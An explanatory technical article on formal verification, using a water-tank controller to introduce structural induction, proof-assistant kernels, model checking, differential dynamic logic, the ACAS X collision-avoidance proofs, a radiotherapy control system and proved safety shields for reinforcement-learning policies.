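# Formal verification of symbolic controllers and the limits of proofs for learned components

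## What is a proof by structural induction, and how does a machine check it?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what someone requires of it. A person first writes a specification, which states the requirement as a formula in a fixed logic. Tests show how the program behaved on the inputs tried, while a proof covers every input within the specification's scope but nothing the specification leaves out.

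Systems that learn usually contain ordinary code next to the trained part. A controller is a program that reads the state of a system and chooses the next action. It is symbolic if an engineer can read it as code, rules, a decision tree or a state machine. A shield blocks or replaces the action of a policy (whatever rule picks the actions, trained or hand-written) when that action could lead to a violation of the specification. Reward code computes the score on which a learning system trains. All of these are written in a programming language, and people have been proving properties of programs for more than half a century. A neural network, by contrast, is a fixed formula full of numbers set by training. Some people who work on verification argue that the classic proof method does not work on networks because they have no recursive structure to exploit. To judge that argument, we need to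 know what this structure is and how a proof uses it.

### Data built from constructors

Logicians already used structural induction widely when Burstall's *Proving properties of programs by structural induction* (1968) developed it for programmers. Burstall defined data structures using basic objects, which he called atoms, and a finite set of construction operations, each of which combines a fixed number of objects into a new one. Every structure has only one set of components and can be built from atoms in finitely many steps, which rules out a circular list, whose tail leads back to its own head.

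An inductive datatype is a type whose values are all built by a fixed set of operations, called its constructors. The natural numbers have two constructors, zero and succ, where succ takes a number to the next one, so 3 is succ(succ(succ(zero))). Lists also have two: nil is the empty list, and cons(h, t) puts an element h in front of a list t. According to the official tutorial for Lean, a programming language in which people also write machine-checked proofs, an inductive type contains only the values its constructors build, and different constructors never build the same value. Every list is therefore either nil or cons(h, t) for some h and t, and never both.

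Functions on such data are usually recursive, meaning that they call themselves. To join two lists, append(nil, bs) returns bs, and append(cons(h, t), bs) returns cons(h, append(t, bs)). The inner call receives t, which is smaller than the original list, so the recursion must end. Proof systems require some such guarantee. Lean's *Recursive Definitions* explains that unrestricted recursion would permit circular proofs, in which a proposition is used to prove itself. The simplest way to guarantee that recursion ends is structural recursion, where every recursive call receives a structurally smaller piece of the argument.

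### One case per constructor

The proper constituents of a structure are its components, their components, and so on. Burstall's induction principle is that if a structure has some property whenever all its proper constituents have it, then every structure has the property. An atom or an empty list has no proper constituents, so the prover must establish the property for it directly. In practice, one writes a case for each constructor and, within that case, assumes the claim for the parts (the induction hypothesis).

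Structural induction can assume the property for a structure's constituents without circularity because every structure is built in finitely many steps. If some structure lacked the property, one could descend through its constituents until reaching a structure that lacks the property while all its own constituents have it. The proof's case for that structure's constructor rules this out.

Structural induction needs only two short calculations to prove that length(append(as, bs)) equals length(as) + length(bs) for all of the infinitely many possible lists. If as is nil, both sides are length(bs). If as is cons(h, t), the left side is 1 + length(append(t, bs)), which equals 1 + length(t) + length(bs) by the induction hypothesis. This is the right side, because the length of cons(h, t) is 1 + length(t).

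Structural induction also applies to programs, since programs are data too. Burstall treated arithmetic expressions as an inductive datatype with three constructors: a constant, an identifier, or an operator applied to two expressions. He then wrote a small compiler from expressions to instructions for a stack machine and proved that, for every expression e and every stack s, running the compiled code for e on s leaves s as it was with the value of e on top. The proof depends on the theorem covering every stack. In the case for an operator, the machine evaluates the second expression and pushes its value, then runs the code for the first, so the proof needs the hypothesis about the first expression on a stack that is already one item taller. If Burstall had stated the theorem only for the empty stack, it would still have been true, but the induction would have failed. Finding a statement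 strong enough for the induction to work is often the hard part of such proofs.

Burstall's other example shows how much depends on the specification. He proved that a tree-based sorting program always returns an ordered list. The output does contain the same items as the input, but the theorem doesn't require this, so a program that always returned the empty list would also satisfy it.

### The tank and its controllers

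From here on, we use the example of a water tank with capacity 100 and current level x. At each step, a controller chooses an inflow a between 0 and 10, and users draw off an outflow w, which is at least 0 but otherwise unpredictable. The next level is max(0, x + a − w), and all quantities are whole numbers.

Controllers for the tank are programs in a language with two constructors. Act(n) orders an inflow of n. If(x ≤ k, p, q) compares the level with a threshold k and hands over to controller p if the test succeeds and to controller q if it fails. One such program is

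If(x ≤ 50, Act(10), If(x ≤ 90, Act(5), Act(0))),

which fills fast when the tank is half empty, slowly up to 90, and then stops. Nothing limits how deeply the tests nest. A recursive evaluator gives the programs their meaning:

```
eval(Act(n), x)            = n
eval(If(x ≤ k, p, q), x)   = eval(p, x)   if x ≤ k
                             eval(q, x)   otherwise
```

At level 72 the controller above fails its first test, passes its second, and orders 5.

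The valve cannot deliver more than 10, so a sensible first requirement is that no controller outputs a higher value. We call the numbers inside a program's Act constructors its leaves. The theorem is that if every leaf of a controller c is at most 10, then eval(c, x) is at most 10 for every level x. We prove it by structural induction on c.

*Case Act(n).* The output is n. It is also the only leaf, so it is at most 10 by assumption.

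*Case If(x ≤ k, p, q).* We assume the theorem holds for p and q. Every leaf of p or q is also a leaf of the whole program, so it is at most 10. Then eval(p, x) and eval(q, x) are both at most 10 by the induction hypotheses. The program outputs one of these two numbers, so its output is at most 10.

A single controller would not need induction, because the legal levels run from 0 to 100 and 101 test runs would cover them all. The inductive proof also covers every other controller, of any depth, including those that a search procedure or learning algorithm has not yet written. To apply the theorem to a new program, one only has to inspect its leaves.

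The converse of the theorem is false. If(x ≤ 50, Act(3), If(x ≤ 20, Act(99), Act(0))) violates the leaf condition but never outputs more than 3, because no level is both above 50 and at most 20. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the tank won't overflow. Act(10) satisfies the leaf condition, but with no outflow it takes an empty tank to 100 in ten steps and to 110 in eleven. Ruling out overflow requires induction over time, on the number of steps executed. *Proving Programs by Structural Induction* (Keller, 2009) lists this as a separate pattern from induction on data.

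### What the machine checks

A proof assistant is software in which people write proofs like this one and have a computer check every step. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Lean and Rocq treat a theorem statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type. For example, a proof that "A implies B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Lean and Rocq therefore check a proof by type checking, much as a compiler does when it rejects code that adds a number to a piece of text.

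An inductive proof is, under this reading, a recursive function that produces a proof for each value of the datatype. When a user declares the controller language, the proof assistant generates an induction principle from the two constructors:

```
For every property P of controllers,
  if  P(Act(n)) holds for every n,
  and P(p) and P(q) imply P(If(x ≤ k, p, q)) for every k, p, q,
  then P(c) holds for every controller c.
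```

Rocq derives induction on natural numbers in the same way, from zero and successor. The complete proof of the leaf theorem, called the proof term, applies the induction principle to one property and two smaller terms. The property is "if every leaf of c is at most 10, then eval(c, x) is at most 10 for every x". The first smaller term takes a number n and a proof that n ≤ 10, and must return a proof that eval(Act(n), x) ≤ 10. The checker unfolds the definition of eval, which reduces eval(Act(n), x) to n, so it accepts the proof that n ≤ 10. The second term takes k, p, q and the two induction hypotheses, and splits on whether x ≤ k. If it used the hypothesis about p in both branches, the checker would reject the proof, because the second branch needs a statement about eval(q, x) and that hypothesis is about eval(p, x).

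Instead of writing proof terms by hand, users write tactics, short commands such as "do induction on c" or "split on the condition" that each construct a piece of the term. The code behind a tactic may run to thousands of lines and contain bugs, and a language model may have chosen the sequence of tactics. Neither affects the validity of the theorem, because the finished term still has to pass a separate component called the kernel. Rocq's developers describe their kernel as a type checker. They call the principle behind this division the de Bruijn criterion, after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn: the trusted code should be small and well delimited, however complex the rest of the system becomes. Isabelle follows an older design known as LCF, in which only a few kernel functions can create an object of type "theorem", so every tactic must go through them. *The kernel and the De Bruijn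 criterion* points out that both designs still depend on a correct kernel, since soundness can be broken by a wrong inference function in LCF or a wrong checker in Rocq.

A kernel can itself contain bugs, and Lean's release notes from July 2026 describe two. According to the notes of Lean (2026) for version 4.32.1, the developers fixed the first on 22 July, after Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process could make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which every theorem follows. Such a program already had more direct ways to cheat, and Lean's recommended procedure for checking suspect proofs, which uses a tool called comparator, was not vulnerable. Ramana Kumar found the second bug, which made the kernel skip part of its type checking for certain nested inductive types. This bug was more serious because an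 attacker could exploit it even through comparator, according to the notes of Lean (2026) for version 4.32.2, dated 28 July.

A third case concerns induction itself. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs many Lean checkers on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject. One of the invalid proofs, *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, exploits a flaw in how the official kernel generated induction principles. For one contrived datatype, the case for a constructor expected four arguments, but the rule for computing with the principle supplied only three, omitting the induction hypothesis. This made it possible to prove False. Versions up to 4.33.0 (August 2026) accepted the proof, and the developers have since fixed the flaw.

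In each case, the remedy is to check the proof with a second kernel. Because a proof term is plain data, anyone can write another kernel and run it on the same term. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker written in Lean itself, which can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and is 20 to 50 per cent slower than the C++ original. The paper also proves parts of the kernel correct. Checkers that independently construct the induction principle reject the proof with the missing hypothesis, and nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, did not share Kumar's bug. However, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the official kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda, so agreement between two checkers is strong evidence but not proof. Triggering these flaws required deliberately constructed proofs, so they pose no practical danger to the two-case theorem about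 the tank. They matter when a proof may have been written to fool the checker. Even with a perfect kernel, readers must still trust other things, first of all that the formal statement means what they think it means.

### Testing, model checking and SMT solving

Other methods also produce evidence about programs, often with much less effort, and the tank shows where each one fits.

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs. For one controller and 101 levels, testing can cover every case, which amounts to a proof. Most software cannot be tested exhaustively, so tests cover only "specimen input data", as Burstall complained.

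A model checker explores every state that a model of the system can reach. For the tank with one particular controller, it starts from an initial level, follows every possible outflow, and continues until no new levels appear. Outflow has no upper limit in the example, but any outflow beyond x + a empties the tank, so each level has finitely many successors. The tool can thus decide whether the level ever passes 100 without anyone having to devise an argument. If the level does pass 100, the tool returns the run that leads there.

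A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula that may include arithmetic and searches for values that make it true. To verify a controller, the user asks the solver for a counterexample, such as a level x at which the output exceeds 10. If the solver reports that no such x exists, the output of that controller never exceeds 10 at any level. This also works for real-valued levels, which no list of test runs could cover completely. Leonardo de Moura created the SMT solver Z3, which the slides of Lean (2026) call state-of-the-art, before he started Lean. An SMT solver is a large program, and the user has to trust all of it unless it also produces evidence that something simpler can check.

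In their basic form, the last two methods, a search through states and a formula for one fixed tree, do not prove the theorem about every controller, because there are infinitely many controllers, with no bound on their depth. Imandra's *Induction*, part of the documentation of a commercial verification system, notes that systems with infinite state spaces usually call for some form of induction.

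Proof by induction can be partly automated. Imandra chooses an induction scheme itself where it can. By default, the scheme follows the recursion of a function in the claim rather than the constructors of the datatype. For the leaf theorem, a scheme taken from eval would give a hypothesis only about the branch that the evaluator enters. Structural induction gives hypotheses about both branches, but the proof uses only one at each level, so either scheme works. A model checker that finds a violation shows it to the user. When no induction scheme works, the user learns little, because the theorem may be false or only stated too weakly for the induction to succeed, as with the empty stack in Burstall's compiler.

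### The network

The trained component in all that follows is, unless the text says otherwise, a feedforward ReLU network. ReLU is the function max(0, z), applied to each entry of a vector separately. A network with L layers computes

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i) \quad \text{for } 1 \le i < L, \qquad f(x) = W_L h_{L-1} + b_L$$

where x is the input, each W is a matrix of weights and each b a vector of offsets. Training sets the numbers in W and b. The shape of the formula stays the same throughout. Since every piece is either linear or a ReLU, the whole function is piecewise linear: flat facets that meet at creases.

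A network can run the tank. With one hidden layer of two units, this one orders the full 10 up to level 80, tapers off to 0 at level 100, and stays there:

$$f(x) = 10 - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 80) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 100)$$

Levels and flows are now real numbers. The output also never exceeds 10, but the network has no leaves where we can check this. On its own, the last term would increase the output without limit as x grows. The bound holds only because ReLU(x − 80) is never smaller than ReLU(x − 100), which depends on these particular weights.

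## What can be proved about a controller written as a program?

The leaf theorem bounds a controller's output at one moment. Whether the tank overflows depends on many successive outputs and on how much water people draw in between. A proof about overflow therefore has to cover the closed loop, meaning the controller and the tank together over time.

### Induction over time

A run of the tank never ends, so nobody can check all of it step by step. Induction over time reduces the problem to a single step. The prover picks an invariant, a property of the state that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The invariant then holds at every step of every run, which proves the safety requirement if the invariant implies it.

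The tank's level must never exceed 100. The simplest candidate for the invariant is this requirement itself, x ≤ 100. We assume the tank starts at a legal level, so the invariant holds at the start. To check that each step preserves it, we take any level x up to 100 and follow the controller from before, If(x ≤ 50, Act(10), If(x ≤ 90, Act(5), Act(0))). Outflow only lowers the next level, so the worst case is no outflow.

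*Case x ≤ 50.* The controller orders 10, and the next level is at most 60.

*Case 50 < x ≤ 90.* The controller orders 5, and the next level is at most 95.

*Case 90 < x ≤ 100.* The controller orders 0, and the next level is at most 100.

These cases cover every legal level, so the tank never overflows, whatever the users do. Checking every run individually would be impractical, because three branches allow up to 3²⁰ sequences of decisions over twenty steps, about 3.5 billion.

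If the threshold is changed from 90 to 98, the first case stays the same, and the last case, which still orders nothing, covers only 99 and 100. The middle case fails because 98 + 5 = 103. The failed case shows an engineer which line to repair. This failure can also happen in operation. If users draw 2 units from a full tank, the level drops to 98, and the next order raises it to 103.

A program can be safe even when the step fails. Suppose the tank starts empty and users only draw multiples of 5. The level is then always a multiple of 5, so it is never 98, and the altered controller is safe. But x ≤ 100 is not an invariant, because the step has to work from every state with x ≤ 100, including states that no run reaches. The stronger property "x ≤ 100 and x is a multiple of 5" works, because the middle case now starts from 95 at most. Burstall had to strengthen his compiler theorem for the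 same reason.

The proof also applies to a model of the tank in which the controller reads the true level. If the sensor reads up to 5 units too low, the original controller is still safe, because the middle branch then applies up to a true level of 95. With an error of 6, the same program can let the tank reach 101, because a level of 96 reads as 90. The theorem covers a faulty sensor only if the model includes the error.

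### One program, or every program in the language

The overflow proof covers only one controller, so changing the threshold requires a new proof. The leaf theorem and termination hold for every program in the controller language. Because eval is structurally recursive, every controller produces an output at every level, after at most as many tests as the depth of its tree.

No such theorem can promise that every controller avoids overflow, since Act(10) doesn't. But we can write a checker and prove, once, that every controller it accepts is safe:

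```
check(Act(n), h)           = (h + n ≤ 100)
check(If(x ≤ k, p, q), h)  = check(p, min(h, k)) and check(q, h)
```

The argument h is an upper bound on the level when the evaluator reaches this part of the tree. The theorem is that if check(c, h) succeeds, then x + eval(c, x) ≤ 100 for every x ≤ h. The proof is by structural induction on c. For Act(n), x + n is at most h + n, which the check has confirmed is at most 100. For If(x ≤ k, p, q), a level that passes the test is at most min(h, k), so the induction hypothesis for p applies. Otherwise, the level is still at most h, and the hypothesis for q applies. If check(c, 100) succeeds, it therefore proves the step needed to extend the bound to whole runs by induction over time.

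Checking a new controller now takes one pass over its leaves. The checker accepts the original tree and rejects the one with threshold 98. It also rejects some safe controllers, such as the earlier one with an Act(99) that no level reaches, because it tracks only upper limits.

Compiler correctness is another theorem about a whole language. It matters because machine code controls the valve, while all the proofs so far are about source text. Burstall's compiler handled only arithmetic expressions. *Practical Verification of Safety-Critical Systems* (Pernsteiner, doctoral thesis, University of Washington, 2018) describes a way to prove correct compilation for the specialised languages of real control systems. A denotation function, defined by recursion over the syntax, turns each program into a function in the proof assistant's own language. In the tank language, Act(n) would become the function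 that returns n for every x, and If(x ≤ k, p, q) would become the function that tests whether x ≤ k, then applies the function for p if it is and the function for q if not. The correctness proof has one case per constructor.

Œuf, a general-purpose compiler, then translates such functions from Rocq's language into x86 machine code, with a proof that their behaviour stays the same. That proof takes the most work, but it can be reused for every source language. Pernsteiner used the method to build a verified compiler for a fragment of EPICS, a language for controlling scientific instruments. The compiled programs still depend on an unverified memory allocator. Verifying compilers does seem to prevent bugs. Random testing found many bugs in ordinary C compilers but, according to Pernsteiner, none in the verified parts of CompCert, the C compiler whose later stages Œuf uses.

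### Continuous motion

Real water doesn't move in steps. Between two decisions the level changes continuously, at the rate x′ = a − w. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for such hybrid systems, in which a program makes discrete choices and physical quantities follow differential equations. Its programs contain assignments, tests, choices and loops, and also motions of the form

$$x' = f(x)\ \&\ Q$$

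which the system may follow for any length of time as long as the condition Q holds. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of the program α. A typical safety theorem has the form

$$\mathit{init} \to [(\mathit{control};\ \mathit{motion})^*]\ \mathit{safe}$$

where the star stands for any number of repetitions. Induction over time handles the loop exactly as it did for the tank. The motion needs something else, because a continuous motion has no next step.

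The prover needs a differential invariant, a property that the motion preserves once it is true. The corresponding axiom in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016) requires the property to hold at the beginning and its differential, a condition on the rates of change, to hold throughout the motion. The prover does not have to solve the differential equation.

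For the tank, suppose the controller acts at least once per unit of time. Let t be the time since its last decision and x₀ the level at that moment. The claim is that x ≤ x₀ + a·t. The two sides are equal at t = 0. After that, the left side changes at rate a − w and the right side at rate a. Since w is never negative, the left side never exceeds the right. Because t is at most 1, the level stays at or below x₀ + a, and the three earlier cases complete the proof.

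The property x ≤ 100 would fail this test on its own, because the level can be rising while the valve is open. The proof therefore first establishes the bound x ≤ x₀ + a·t and then uses it, which is called a differential cut. Such intermediate facts add no proving power for discrete loops, but *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (2018) reports that they do for differential equations, and that "differential ghosts", extra variables with their own equations, add still more. With all three principles, the calculus can decide whether any candidate in real arithmetic is an invariant of a given polynomial differential equation. If it is, an algorithm can find a formal proof, according to *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026). Someone still has to supply the candidate, and *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization* (2019), which extends the theory beyond polynomials,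 identifies finding succinct invariants as the remaining practical challenge.

### Collision avoidance in the air

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X as the next generation of the collision-avoidance system on board large aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot a vertical advisory, such as "Do Not Climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The aim is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The core of the system is a table of scores for each advisory, which an optimisation algorithm computed in advance. (For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, researchers trained neural networks to approximate such a table.) The table defines 29,212,664 regions, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch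 and Platzer, 2021) estimates that a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion cases.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, first worked out when each advisory is safe, without using the table. An advisory's safe region is the set of relative positions and speeds from which the pilot can follow the advisory in any permitted way without a near collision. They found this region by considering a pilot who does the minimum needed to comply. When told to climb, this pilot accelerates upwards at the minimum rate, a quarter of gravity, and then holds the minimum climb rate, so the path is a parabola followed by a straight line. Every other compliant flight stays on or above that path, so there is no near collision if the intruder stays far enough below it or off to the side.

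The first theorem, in the compact notation of *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) with simplified superscripts, is

$$(\mathit{init} \wedge L) \to [((\mathit{advisory};\ ?L\ \cup\ \mathit{skip});\ \mathit{acc};\ \mathit{motion})^*]\ \mathit{nocol}$$

L, the loop invariant, means that the intruder is in the safe region of the current advisory. In each round, the system either keeps its advisory (skip) or issues a new one that passes the test ?L. The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and both aircraft move. No near collision occurs, however many times the loop repeats. The table doesn't appear in the theorem.

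Jeannin and colleagues checked the proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. They described the safe region both as a statement about all future times, which suits proofs, and as explicit formulas, which a computer can evaluate quickly, and proved the two equivalent. An earlier attempt to prove safety directly from the explicit formulas had been much harder. Most of the work went into simplifying arithmetic with up to 18 variables, and the proofs rely on the commercial program Mathematica for some of that arithmetic. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents an automatic way to obtain the explicit formulas, says the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work.

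The first model assumes that the aircraft fly head-on and that the pilot reacts at once. Further theorems in the same paper allow a delay and other horizontal angles. All these theorems assume a single intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues later let the intruder manoeuvre, within limits on its acceleration, by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. Their theorems guarantee only that the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whereas the earlier theorems guarantee that every compliant manoeuvre avoids one.

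Jeannin and colleagues then used the explicit formulas to check the table in run 13, a development version of ACAS X. They compared its advisories with the proved conditions at all 648 billion combinations of values that it stores, which took a ten-machine cluster about eight days. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition but another advisory would have passed. They found about 15 billion counterexamples among the 196 billion states with no previous advisory, though the number depends on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration.

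Most of these were not design errors. ACAS X deliberately starts with mild advice, to avoid disturbing pilots, and corrects it later if necessary. After the designers complained that the condition was too strict, Jeannin and colleagues defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe, and proved a theorem for this weaker condition too. It had between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples. Some of these may also be safe, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but nobody has proved them necessary.

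Some of the advisories were plainly bad. In one case, the intruder is 20 seconds away, 600 feet above the pilot's own aircraft and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the pilot's aircraft climbs at 1,980 feet per minute. If both continue, the pilot's aircraft passes more than 500 feet above the intruder. The table's advisory is "Do Not Climb", and a pilot who levels off ends up in a near collision unless a later advisory prevents it. The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it. In another case, both aircraft are descending and the advisory is to maintain the descent. An immediate advisory to climb would have avoided the intruder, but after the advisory to descend, even the strongest later advisory in either direction comes too late.

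Jeannin and colleagues rightly call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. They did not check the real system's interpolation between stored values, and they assumed exact positions and speeds, whereas the real system works from noisy estimates. The theorem about safe regions holds for all states of the model, but their results for the table hold only at the points they examined.

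### A radiotherapy machine

Pernsteiner's thesis also reports on the Clinical Neutron Therapy System at the University of Washington Medical Center, which aims a neutron beam at patients' tumours from a rotating arm, the gantry. The system's engineers had rewritten the control software in EPICS. The beam must turn off during treatment if any machine setting leaves the prescribed tolerance, unless the operator has overridden the check.

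Meeting the requirement depends on the control software, an industrial controller, a chain of mechanical relays and the network that connects them. No single tool can analyse them all, so the design has two levels. A model of the whole system, written in the specification language Alloy, expresses the argument that the parts together meet the requirement. Each assumption about a part is supported by evidence from either an analysis tool or an expert's signed inspection. For the control software, an SMT-based verifier starts from an arbitrary state and sensor reading and searches for a case in which an out-of-tolerance reading fails to trigger the shut-off. Because the starting state is arbitrary, the check covers every run and needs no separate invariant. The analysis is also easier because the software allocates no memory while running and responds to each event in a bounded number of steps.

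The model and the tools came to 2,700 lines of code, about half the length of the control software. A complete check took 53 minutes, nearly all of it in the verifier. The work turned up several faults:

- The check on the gantry angle was meant to treat 360 degrees as equal to 0. By mistake it treated any two angles equally far from 180 as equal, so a gantry at 200 degrees would satisfy a prescription for 160. The hospital's engineers had found this first, in a production run. They told the researchers only that a gantry bug existed, and the verifier produced a counterexample.
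- A library function for cutting a piece out of an array dropped the last element, contrary to its documentation, and the control software worked correctly only because of that bug. After an upgrade to a corrected library, the beam might have failed to turn off. The engineers had not known this.
- Of 59 references to records that did not exist locally, three came from a misspelt name that would have kept certain error conditions from the operator. Most of the others pointed to records on another installation.

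Formalizing the argument also exposed a hidden assumption that the network never loses a message. Alloy produced a run in which the network lost one and the beam stayed on, so the model now includes this assumption explicitly.

This evidence is weaker than a theorem about all runs of the whole machine. Alloy examined sequences of at most ten events, which covers the known treatment scenarios, and the evidence about the relays depends on human inspection. Pernsteiner used Rocq to get stronger evidence for narrower claims. One proof shows that the software's status flags, which are stored as floating-point numbers, only ever hold whole numbers, so a value like 0.5 cannot disrupt the safety logic. Such a proof needs a formal definition of what EPICS programs do. None existed, so Pernsteiner wrote one for the parts in use and compared it with the real implementation on more than 238 million small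 programs. The comparison revealed one discrepancy, which has since been corrected.

### Small cases, and too many of them

Decision trees, state machines and programmatic policies (policies that a search or learning algorithm outputs as code) all take one of finitely many explicit branches at each step and do something simple there. The proof can also use the branch condition as a fact. In the tank example, the test x ≤ 90 limited the next level to 95.

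The proof does not depend on where the program came from. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* presents Marvel, a system that makes verification part of the training loop. Marvel computes a conservative approximation of everything the controller and its environment can do together, then adjusts the controller to reduce the worst violation of the safety requirement.

Larger controllers are harder to verify for several reasons. Ten state machines with four states each have more than a million joint states. If a tool follows both sides of every branch, the number of paths can double at each one. Pernsteiner ran into this problem with a Python script that loads prescriptions, and kept it manageable by merging states that differed only in their numbers. With more variables, even a single branch can pose a hard arithmetic problem, as happened in the ACAS X proofs, which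 had 18 variables.

The ACAS X table is itself a program with explicit cases, and an engineer can read any entry. But the optimiser filled it in without producing a short reason why the entries are right, so a proof has to check the regions one at a time. The safe-region theorem avoids this because it holds for any source of advisories. If an aircraft computer applied the test ?L to each new advisory and kept the old one whenever the test failed, the theorem would apply, within the model's assumptions, whatever the table contained.

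## What does a proved shield guarantee when the policy behind it is untrusted?

Filtering the ACAS X table through the test ?L would be an example of shielding, in which a filter blocks or replaces a policy's unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Some errors may be dangerous, so the shield filters actions both during and after training.

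### From a model to a list of allowed actions

A synthesis tool builds a shield from a model of the environment and a specification. We make the earlier task harder by giving the tank a slow valve. The inflow can be 0, 5 or 10. It can rise by any amount but fall by at most 5 per step, so an inflow of 10 can be followed only by 5 or 10. The state now includes the last inflow as well as the level. The specification is still that the level never exceeds 100.

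Suppose a shield checks only the next level. At level 88 it accepts an inflow of 10, because the tank will then hold at most 98. But the valve cannot close in one step, so the following inflow is at least 5, and if nobody draws water, the level reaches at least 103. Level 98 after an inflow of 10 therefore satisfies the specification, but the shield can no longer guarantee that the next level will. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) make the same point in *RECREG*, where a state not labelled "unsafe" may still lead almost inevitably to one that is.

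To find the lost states, the tool treats control as a game between the controller and the environment. In each round the controller picks an inflow that the valve can deliver, and then the environment picks an outflow. The controller loses if the level ever passes 100. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. To compute it, the tool starts with every state that satisfies the specification, deletes those from which every available inflow could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats until a pass deletes nothing.

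The tank has 101 legal levels and three possible last inflows, which makes 303 states. After an inflow of 0 or 5, the controller can order 0, which never raises the level, so the first pass keeps all of these states. After an inflow of 10, the smallest possible order is 5, so the first pass removes levels 96 to 100. The second pass removes nothing, because an order of 5 at level 95 leads at worst to level 100 with a last inflow of 5, which is still in the set. The winning region therefore has 298 states. A slower valve would need more passes. If the inflow could take any whole number up to 10 but fall by only 1 per step, closing the valve from 10 would let in another 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 units, so states with a last inflow of 10 would be in the winning region only at levels up to 55.

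The shield allows an action if every state the action can lead to lies in the winning region. It therefore allows an inflow of 10 up to level 85, an inflow of 5 up to level 95, and an inflow of 0 whenever the valve can deliver it.

No safe shield could be more lenient. At level 86, an inflow of 10 with the valve wide open can leave 96 units in the tank, and from there no controller can rule out an overflow. The shield therefore never blocks an action of a policy that never risks an overflow. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls this property maximal permissiveness.

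### A proof that leaves the policy out

The theorem is that if the tank starts in the winning region and every order passes through the shield, the level never exceeds 100. The proof is by induction over time, with the winning region as the invariant. The base case holds by assumption. For the inductive step, we take any state in the region and look at what the policy orders.

*Case 1: the order is allowed.* By definition, the next state is in the region for every possible outflow.

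In Case 2, the order is not allowed, so the shield substitutes an allowed one. An allowed order always exists. If the last inflow was 0 or 5, 0 is allowed. If the last inflow was 10, the level is at most 95, so 5 is allowed. The next state is again in the region.

The proof doesn't depend on how the policy picks its orders. The policy could be a network with a billion weights, a random number generator, or an opponent who has read the shield's code, and retraining the policy doesn't require a new proof. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) notes that work in formal methods usually treats the AI system as a black box whose actions might be adversarial.

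The theorem assumes that the tank behaves as modelled and that the shield receives the true level and the true last inflow. It does not guarantee that the policy is useful. A policy that always orders 0 never triggers the shield, but the users run out of water.

### Computed shields and proved shields

The proof above is about a mathematical definition, but the shield that filters actions is a program or a table. If a synthesis tool produced it, the user has to trust the tool. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents one such tool, TempestPy, a Python library built on a probabilistic model checker. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold, and the tool computes the risk of every action in every state. The user also writes a function that translates each observation from the training environment into a state of the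 model. A bug in the model checker or in this function can let an unsafe action through without any proof failing.

A proof assistant can remove the synthesis tool from the trusted base without anyone verifying the tool. For the tank, the proof assistant would take the 298 states as a candidate set and check both cases of the proof for each state. How the tool found the set does not matter, because a set containing a lost state fails the check.

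When quantities are continuous, no table can list the states, and formulas take their place. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train at position x with speed v that must stop before a point e. In each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, the driver either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A. The invariant is that the train can still stop in time:

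$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le e$$

Accelerating is allowed only if this will still be true after T more seconds of acceleration:

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \le e$$

Suppose the train moves at 20 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, accelerates at half that rate, and has a control cycle of 2 seconds. It needs 200 metres to stop, but the shield stops it from accelerating once it has less than 261.5 metres left. With between 200 and 261.5 metres left, the train is not yet in danger but may only brake.

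An expert can use KeYmaera X, the prover used for ACAS X, to prove that a controller that freely chooses between braking and permitted acceleration never passes e. The proof covers every sequence of these choices, including those of a learned driver filtered by the second formula. Turning the formulas into a running monitor could still introduce errors. *ModelPlex*, on which *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) builds, addresses this by deriving the monitor from the verified model, with a proof that connects the two. Another tool, VeriPhy, can then produce verified machine code for the monitor.

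### When the model is wrong

A shield's proof guarantees nothing about the real system if the model it relies on is wrong. Fulton and Platzer addressed this problem in 2018 with two monitors, which *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. The controller monitor filters actions, as a shield does. The model monitor checks whether the system's observed behaviour is possible under the model.

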